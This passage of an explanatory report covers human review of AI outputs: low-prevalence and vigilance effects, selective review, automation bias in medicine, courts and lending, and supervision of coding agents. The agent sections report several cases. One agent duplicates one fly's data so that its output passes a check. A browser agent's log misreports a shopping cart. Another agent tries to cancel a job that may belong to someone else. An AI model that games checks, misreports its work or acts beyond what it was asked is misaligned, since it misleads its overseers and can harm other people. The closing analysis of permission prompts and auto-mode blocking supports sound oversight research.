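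The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, which few workplaces do.

The threshold table shows that requiring stronger evidence before flagging an error is sensible when errors are rare, if misses and false alarms are equally harmful. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this shift, even though a miss can be disastrous in their work. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people work in pairs and slowing them down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*,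 the only one that worked was giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms. This remedy is related to seeding errors among real cases.

Mind wandering may explain part of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of searches. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for much of the prevalence effect. If that is right, telling reviewers to be more suspicious will do little to help those who have stopped paying attention. However, the experiment relied on people's own reports and did not control when their minds wandered.

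People also detect less the longer they work on a task, which is why Bainbridge described a half-hour limit. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) trace the research to Norman Mackworth, who began publishing on it in 1948. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15% drop in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that half of the typical decline occurs in the first 15 minutes.

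Researchers still disagree about the cause. Many early studies found that people became stricter over time without becoming less sensitive, but a later meta-analysis of 42 studies found a loss of sensitivity in most conditions. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop looking for a while, which produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms. This is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations.

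Breaks are a sensible precaution whichever of these explanations is right. In one early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Using the agency's figures, that schedule would require 92 reviewers instead of 84. Most of this research used letters, images, lights or tones, so its percentages will not apply exactly to reviewers who read benefit decisions and have to open and close each case.

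### Choosing which cases to review

An agency with 20 reviewers cannot give every case 3 minutes. It can review everything briefly, review a random sample properly, or review only the cases that some signal marks as uncertain or severe. The table compares these choices, assuming that a 43-second check catches 30% of errors, a 3-minute check still catches 70%, and both have a 5% false-alarm rate. It also assumes that the 2,400 most suspicious cases contain 60 of the 100 errors and the top 500 contain 40.

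| Policy | Errors caught | Errors missed | Wrong overrides | Wrong results | Cost if a missed error counts 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| All 10,000, 43 seconds each | 30 | 70 | 495 | 565 | 7,495 |
| Random 2,400 | 17 | 83 | 119 | 202 | 8,419 |
| Top 2,400 flagged | 42 | 58 | 117 | 175 | 5,917 |
| Top 500 flagged | 28 | 72 | 23 | 95 | 7,223 |

For the same staff time, flagging catches two and a half times as many errors as a random sample. It also makes the condition for review easier to meet, because errors are more common among flagged cases. The top 500 contain 11.5 correct outputs for each wrong one, which is below the reviewers' ratio of 14, so reviewing them is better than no review even if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If missed errors are very harmful, reviewing more cases is better. Reviewing 500 cases also leaves time to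 spare, since 20 people sharing the work could spend 14 minutes on each case.

Answers should not be flagged for review on uncertainty alone. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks answers by the chance of an error, times its severity, times how readily a reviewer could fix it, divided by the cost of the review. The test used 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, with room to review 20%. Random selection left 80% of the wrong answers unreviewed. Ranking by risk left 60.5%, close to the minimum of 60%, because there were 360 wrong answers and room to review only 144. The fuller ranking left no fewer wrong answers unreviewed, but about 102 of those it selected could be fixed from the evidence, compared with 43 when ranking by risk. No human reviewers took part, and flags would be much less reliable if only 1% of answers were wrong.

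How well a system flags cases for human review can matter more than how accurate it is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 cases a day and 3 minutes per review, the first would need 33 reviewers and the second 25.

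Projections of what selective review will achieve can be too optimistic. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always right and that the system's confidence scores are accurate. If reviewers were always right, the agency's reviewers would fix all 60 errors in the top 2,400 outputs and spoil nothing, instead of fixing 42 and spoiling 117 correct outputs. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) is more careful. It limits the review queue to what reviewers have time to check, counts the errors that remain after review, and recommends that deployers measure how often reviewers accept wrong outputs and change correct ones.

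Flags miss errors that look normal. Reviewers who start with the least confident outputs and stop when time runs out never see a confident mistake. A hospital that reviewed only the head scans on which Fang and colleagues' models disagreed would have missed 138 of the bleeding detector's 592 errors, or 23%. Ranking by ease of repair also misses some errors. In Park and colleagues' test, it put 93% of the wrong numbers in the review queue but none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied.

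Other errors leave no trace in the file. Chohlas-Wood simulated an AI tool that would flag caseworkers' mistakes in food-benefit claims before payment. Such a tool could detect that a wage entry does not match a payslip, but not that an applicant has a second job they never mentioned. Of 27 jurisdictions with payment error rates of 6% or more, 19 fell below that level with flags alone, 25 when reviewers instead searched whole cases ranked by statistical risk, and 26 with both. The review cost of using both was typically about a seventh that of risk ranking alone. These results depend heavily on assumptions, including that 80% of flags are real errors and that checking a flag takes half as long as an ordinary check. The simulation also assumes that a false flag takes five minutes to check but never leads anyone to change a correct payment.

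The agency can set aside some reviews for randomly chosen unflagged cases, but these will not catch many errors. If it flags the top 2,400, the other 7,600 contain 40 errors. A daily sample of 200 of those cases would include about one error on average, and none on about a third of days. Over 20 working days, reviewers would see about 21 errors and catch about 15. That is too few to protect most of the people affected, but it may be enough to reveal a type of error that the flags keep missing.

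## Reviewing an AI recommendation before acting on it

In medicine, courts, lending and benefits, an AI system often makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. The recommendation can change the reviewer's ability to spot errors, which hit-rate arithmetic treats as fixed. For example, a radiologist who would have noticed a tumour without the AI may overlook it after reading that the scan is normal.

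### The steps of a review

Suppose an AI system recommends that a caseworker refuse a housing benefit claim because the applicant earns too much. The caseworker first reads the claim and notes a provisional view, then opens the recommendation. Next, the caseworker checks the applicant's income using evidence that does not come from the system, such as the payslip itself or a call to the employer. The income figure on the system's summary screen is no help, since it will repeat any mistake the system made in reading the payslip. The caseworker then decides and records why.

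A caseworker's reason for disagreeing with a recommendation is useful when it states a fact that a colleague can check, such as "the system counted a one-off redundancy payment as monthly pay". If 20 such entries turn up in a month, the agency has found a fault. An entry like "disagree with score" is too vague to check. Caseworkers also need to give a reason when they agree. Otherwise, one who checked the payslip and one who just clicked "accept" leave identical records.

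Reviewers tend to check too many outputs too briefly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to award undeserved points, or to concentrate on borderline grades.

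People defer to a system more as its output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. An agency can make a recommendation based on a payslip easier to verify, for example, by showing the payslip next to it instead of in another program.

### What wrong advice does to doctors

The mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites shows how strongly bad advice can sway radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion* recounts that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

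Chatbots have a similar effect on doctors who know about the danger. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those with unaltered advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

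Few hospitals would use a system that was wrong half the time. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, each error accounted for a loss of about 28 points. With one error in 50 cases, the average loss would be about half a point, but it would fall entirely on a few patients. Doctors who rarely see an error might also check less. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

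The trial in Pakistan had no group working without AI, so it measures the harm of wrong advice compared with good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level. People also give too little weight to correct advice, as Agarwal and colleagues found in another study cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

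### Research that only adds confidence

Seeking independent evidence may not protect people from a wrong AI recommendation, because they can do it badly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias*, named after people's tendency to favour information that supports their existing beliefs. They chose two-answer questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that most participants would know little about the subject.

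In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, discussed them with GPT-3.5, and answered again. The model answered three of the four correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. If they had accepted all of the model's answers, they would have scored 75%.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their final answers were right 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4. After their research they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. One group was promised $15 for every correct answer, and the same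 thing happened.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the AI's reasoning. In one question, participants had to choose the better of two Lojban translations that differed by a single word. A participant could look up all the other words, find that the AI had explained each one correctly, and be no closer to knowing which translation was better.

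The research was of some use, since confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right. But the findings suggest that a reviewer should start by checking whatever could prove the recommendation wrong. In the housing claim, the refusal depends on the income figure, so the reviewer should check that first. Confirming the applicant's address and date of birth would make the file look well checked without testing the decision.

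Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4, but they did no better than the others. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be useful.

### People with AI compared with AI alone

These results fit a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The paper compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, a difference expressed in standard deviations.

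People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The table also includes Recchia and colleagues' first study.

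| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Answering specialist questions | 55% | 75% | 71% |

This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Someone who knows birds will recognise a bad identification, but a person who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for disagreeing with the AI and will often disagree when it is right.

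Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and reports much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

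### Risk scores in an early experiment

Judges in many US courts see a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. In an early test of how people use such scores, Green and Chen (2019, *Disparate Interactions*) built a score from the records of 47,141 felony defendants and recruited 554 members of the public online. Each participant read 25 short profiles and estimated the chance that the defendant, if released, would be rearrested or miss a court date. One group saw only the profiles, and the other also saw the score.

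With 50% as the cut-off for "high risk", unaided participants wrongly rated 17.7% of harmless defendants as high risk, compared with 14.8% for participants who saw the score and 10.1% for the score alone. Participants could not tell whether the score had done well on the cases they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

The score also had 25.9% more influence on estimates for Black defendants than for white defendants when it was higher than people's unaided estimates. The absolute gap was small, with average estimates rising by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimates, it lowered estimates equally for both groups.

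Participants also went above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Race did not significantly predict these departures once Green and Chen took criminal record, age and type of offence into account. Participants seem to have added to the score when they saw a long record, which the score already included. This double counting hurt Black defendants more because they had more prior convictions on average. The participants were laypeople paid a few dollars, and a judge might behave differently.

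### Why judges depart from risk scores

Judges often depart from risk scores. According to Green and Chen, in 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score. The score recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then drifted back down.

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on judges and find that algorithmic recommendations have at most modest effects on their decisions. The best evidence is the first randomised field trial, which tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score calculated from nine factors, in 1,891 cases. Decisions made with the PSA matched its recommendation 70% of the time, but were no more accurate than decisions made without it. The matches do not show that the PSA influenced judges, who might have decided the same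 way without it. In Virginia, where judges see a score at sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that the score's influence declined over time, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. Most of the tools studied are simple statistical formulas, so judges may respond differently to modern AI.

A judge who overrides an algorithm's recommendation may know something the algorithm leaves out, or may be biased. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, found both in a sample of 62 judges. The judges who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose case reports mentioned aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult, which the algorithm did not consider. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

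Other evidence points to bias or poor judgement. In Virginia, judges who departed from the recommendation gave Black defendants longer sentences, though they may have been responding to something else in the file. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges paid too much attention to the current charge: they were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the charge was minor, and treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious.

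Good overrides are hard to tell from bad ones because a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by using cases assigned at random to strict and lenient judges, since lenient judges release some people whom strict ones would jail. A bank or benefits agency could also assign cases to reviewers at random and compare the results. It could also sort overrides by the reasons reviewers recorded. An override based on a fact missing from the system's data may add knowledge, but a reviewer who cites something the system already counted is probably counting it twice.

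An average over all reviewers would hide differences in how well they override recommendations. An agency that banned overrides because they did not help on average would prevent its worst reviewers' mistakes, but it would also lose its best reviewers' knowledge.

### Remedies and their costs

A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's advice should be harder to sway, but the evidence for this is weak. In Green and Chen's experiment, 58 participants said they formed their own view and then took the score into account, while 79 said they started from the score. Both groups did equally well, but participants chose their own method, which limits what the comparison can show. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, everyone answered before talking to the model, and the probability they gave to the model's answer still rose from about 53% to 81%. Their first answers were little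 better than guesses, so an expert's might hold up better.

With this remedy the AI saves little time, because the reviewer has to work through the whole case unaided. However, keeping both answers on file also lets an organisation count how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one and how often it did the reverse. Doing this for one case in ten, chosen at random, would provide the figures with much less work.

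**Showing uncertainty.** In the 2024 meta-analysis, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference. A rating from outside the system may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 72 doctors with AI training. They were given six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half.

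The true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial cannot show whether the test result or the traffic light made the difference. Running three more models costs little compared with a doctor's time. The danger is that a green light on a wrong answer might make doctors check even less. Wrong answers will sometimes get a green light, as when all five of Fang and colleagues' extra models agreed with a wrong reading of a head scan.

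Evidence is mixed on whether reading an AI's reasons helps a reviewer spot bad advice. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect. In their 2026 analysis, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI gave explanations, but the experiments with and without explanations also differed in other ways. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors whose answers had suffered from a model's biased response did no better after reading its reasoning.

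The form of the explanation seems to matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several forms on radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning worked best, while a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

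An argument against the AI's recommendation may help a reviewer more than another argument for it. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, some participants read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, though the improvement in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. Reading both sides takes longer, and it left participants less sure of answers that were mostly right.

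**A second reader should work independently**, seeing neither the AI's advice nor the first reader's decision. If two people each catch 70% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 91%. If they miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. None of the trials above tested a second human reader, but in Recchia and colleagues' second study, ten extra people researched the questions without any AI answer. Their average score was also 73%, but individual scores varied about three times as much, and two of the ten beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The advice may have made people think alike, though ten is a very small group.

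A second reader roughly doubles the staff time, and the organisation also needs a rule for resolving disagreements. The extra work is hard to justify for a routine benefit claim, but easier to justify for a cancer diagnosis or a decision to take a child into care.

**Training on known errors.** General teaching about AI was not enough to protect the doctors in Pakistan. Practice on real cases, with the right answer shown after each one, is more promising. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people had both, the human and AI together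 tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), although the margin of error includes zero.

No experiment in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something other than feedback could explain the difference. Still, it makes sense that people must learn which explanations to distrust before explanations can help them. A hospital could build a course that gives this feedback from old scans with confirmed diagnoses, including ones the AI got wrong. The course should also include plenty of correct outputs, or the radiologists will learn to override everything. It takes staff away from their work, and it needs new examples whenever an update changes the kinds of errors the AI makes. Courts and lenders would struggle to build one because they don't know what the people they jailed or turned down would have done otherwise.

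Green and Chen tested several conditions in a follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). Some improved performance, but no condition led participants to rely on the score more when it was accurate and less when it was not.

### Does routine review make decisions worse?

If an AI system is better at a task than the people who review its recommendations, the evidence suggests that their review will usually lower accuracy. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Understanding the influence of design-related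 factors on human–AI teaming* reviews several earlier studies of face matching, where people decide whether two photos show the same person, and finds none in which people with AI were more accurate than the AI alone.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if courts followed their algorithm, they could cut pretrial crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. If these figures are right, requiring a human decision means that some patients are misdiagnosed and some defendants are jailed who otherwise would not be.

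But these comparisons leave out much of what a reviewer is meant to do. The doctors in the trial read the same written cases as the model, so they could not examine the patient or notice that the patient's story didn't make sense. Green and Chen's participants saw little more than the five facts behind the score. People with more information sometimes do better than the system. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the PSA field trial and found that the PSA's recommendations alone would have been wrong more often than the judges' decisions, and too harsh on defendants who posed no risk.

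A decision can also involve more than a prediction. A risk score may estimate a 30% chance that a defendant will miss a court date, but even a more accurate estimate would not settle whether that chance is high enough to justify jail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the same trial, concluded that the PSA's recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a community regards missed court dates and new crimes as very costly.

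In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) suggest that if a score makes people pay more attention to risk, they may give less weight to other values, such as a defendant's liberty. This appears to happen in experiments on both pretrial release and lending. Participants who saw risk scores became more averse to risk and showed additional bias, according to NeurIPS's summary of a talk on the research, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. A reviewer who is meant to consider fairness may therefore do so less well after seeing the score.

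The case for having a person review every recommendation is convincing when the reviewer is a judge, or a doctor at the bedside, who has information or responsibilities that the system lacks. It is much weaker for a clerk who compares two photos or copies an income figure, because the clerk sees what the system sees and there is one right answer. If the system has proved more accurate than the clerk at such a task, checking a sample is a better use of the clerk's time than reviewing every output.

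When the reviewer knows more than the AI, dividing the work may be better than having the reviewer repeat the AI's prediction. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although only a controlled experiment could show that the division was the cause. For a loan, the system could estimate the chance of repayment while the officer looks for facts missing from the application, such as a new job that starts next month. The bank would decide in advance how much risk it accepts, so that an applicant's chances do not depend on which officer handles the file.

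## Supervising AI agents as they work

An AI agent plans and carries out steps with tools, for example by running commands or editing files. A reviewer can reject a bad recommendation before it affects anyone, but may find out about an agent's bad decision only after the agent has acted on it. Supervising an agent therefore means following its actions as well as checking the result. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where people use agents most.

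### From a goal to a series of actions

Suppose a researcher who shares a computer cluster with colleagues tells an agent to "cancel my job". A language model interprets the request and plans steps, such as listing the running jobs, finding the researcher's and cancelling it. Software connected to the model runs the first command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case, in which the company's programming agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's.

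Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". It exists because a user who delegates a task also delegates some of the judgement about how to do it. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions analysed in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the decisions.

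A person can step in at five points.

| When | What the person does | In the cluster example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Sets limits | Allows the agent to cancel only jobs under the researcher's account | The person has to foresee what could go wrong |
| After planning | Approves or changes the plan | Notices that the agent will search for the job by name | The agent may depart from the plan |
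| Before an action | Approves or rejects it | Compares the job number in the command with their own | People stop reading if there are many requests |
| During the work | Interrupts | Stops the agent when it starts examining colleagues' jobs | The person has to be watching |
| Afterwards | Audits the result and the steps | Checks the cluster's own log to see whose job ended | The job is already gone |

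Approving every action an agent takes is slow. In Anthropic's data, each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and a typical session had about four instructions. If a user had to approve all 40 actions and spent 30 seconds on each, it would take 20 minutes.

### A right answer by the wrong method

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test whether agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can do ordinary research tasks properly. In one task, the agent received data from videos of fruit flies near a small light. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across flies.

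The agent produced a tidy file with numbers close enough to the right ones to pass. When the team checked its method, they found that it had used one fly as "a proxy for the entire group of flies" and duplicated that fly's data for the rest. By chance, this fly moved at about the average speed. The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with other flies, and it hid how much the flies differed from one another.

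Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight of an agent has four components:

- **Knowledge** is understanding what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and what the task requires. The team knew that the calculation had to start with individual flies.
- **Observation** is being able to see and interpret the agent's steps as well as its output. The output file alone would have hidden the shortcut.
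- **Control** is the ability to direct the work, for instance by requiring a separate figure for each fly or restricting which files the agent can change.
- **Intervention** is stepping in to pause, correct or reverse the work in time.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell that the agent has gone wrong. Passi and Singh argue that companies nevertheless concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation request is easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of US presidents by exchanging 90 messages, a total of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read.

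Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong. The laboratory's lead researcher instead checked whether the analysis still matched the real animal. In another task, a graph of a walking fly's left and right legs should show them alternating. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. But this check misses some errors too. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks right.

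More detailed instructions can prevent some of these errors, but if they become detailed enough, the user has done most of the thinking for the agent. The laboratory team was unusually well placed to find mistakes because its job was to test agents and it examined their records after each run. The fieldwork shows how an agent's error can go unnoticed, but does not measure how often this happens.

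### What developers check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used programming agents. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started, by writing standing instructions, drafting plans with the agent and splitting large tasks into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watched the agent work and mostly relied on reviewing the code afterwards.

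The developers also took shortcuts in that review. Some assumed that the agent had done what its plan said, or that code was correct if it passed the tests. When the subject was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, because the lines "looked legit". Another approved each line because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked.

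Shortcuts make sense for a prototype that nobody will depend on, and several developers used them for that purpose. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did Dhanorkar and colleagues. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, and glancing at the result is riskier after an agent has worked alone for hours.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether programmers catch faults in an AI agent's code when the code passes its tests. They gave 36 programmers six tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic tests in two. In the other two, it passed but contained a hidden fault. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the fault in, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

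Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. Skill in Python, the language of the tasks, also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

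Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful for a short time. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are too small to establish how quickly the effect fades.

A clearer record of the agent's steps may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. A redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident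 in the wrong answer than people using the old display.

People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is a good reason to check an agent's work against something the agent did not write, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

People may supervise an agent better by taking part in its work than by reviewing it afterwards. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested an agent that let users inspect and control each step as it happened. The 16 users found errors that, according to the paper, a review at the end would have missed. This kind of supervision uses up some of the time that the agent saves, so it suits important work, such as a company's annual accounts, better than minor tasks.

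### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

A permission prompt is an agent's request for approval before it acts. It gives the user a chance to prevent harm, but people who see many prompts stop reading them, which developers call *approval fatigue*. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes one software practitioner who clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely and another who sometimes turned them off. Practitioners paid more attention when a request was risky or unexpected, but a person has to read the prompt to notice this.

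Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

A 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but this doesn't show that they catch more dangers in plans, since they may prefer a different design.

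Still, reviewing a plan is probably a better use of a user's attention than reviewing individual commands. The user usually knows what the agent should do, and plans need review much less often. But a plan to "find the researcher's job and cancel it" would look fine even if the agent later picked the wrong job.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people notice a dangerous command. The testers did coding work in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

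Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to *auto mode*, an automated check that decides whether Claude Code may take an action. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rejection rate did not change with the length of the session. Fatigue can explain the decline in testers' rejections but not the low initial rate, so reducing the number of prompts would not be enough to make this kind of review reliable.

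Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers rejected.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where auto mode failed.

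These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, and the company benefits if customers leave its agents running for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from approving a command that would delete a database. People may be more careful with their own work. Anthropic's account of the study does not include false-alarm rates for the testers or auto mode, so their hit rates are hard to compare.

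Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a language model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose manual approval may do different work from people who choose auto mode.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The number of dangerous actions also depends on how much people use their agents. Testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so auto mode would lose its advantage if removing the prompts led people to run nearly eight times as many actions. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code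 changes, which is far too small an increase to cancel the benefit.

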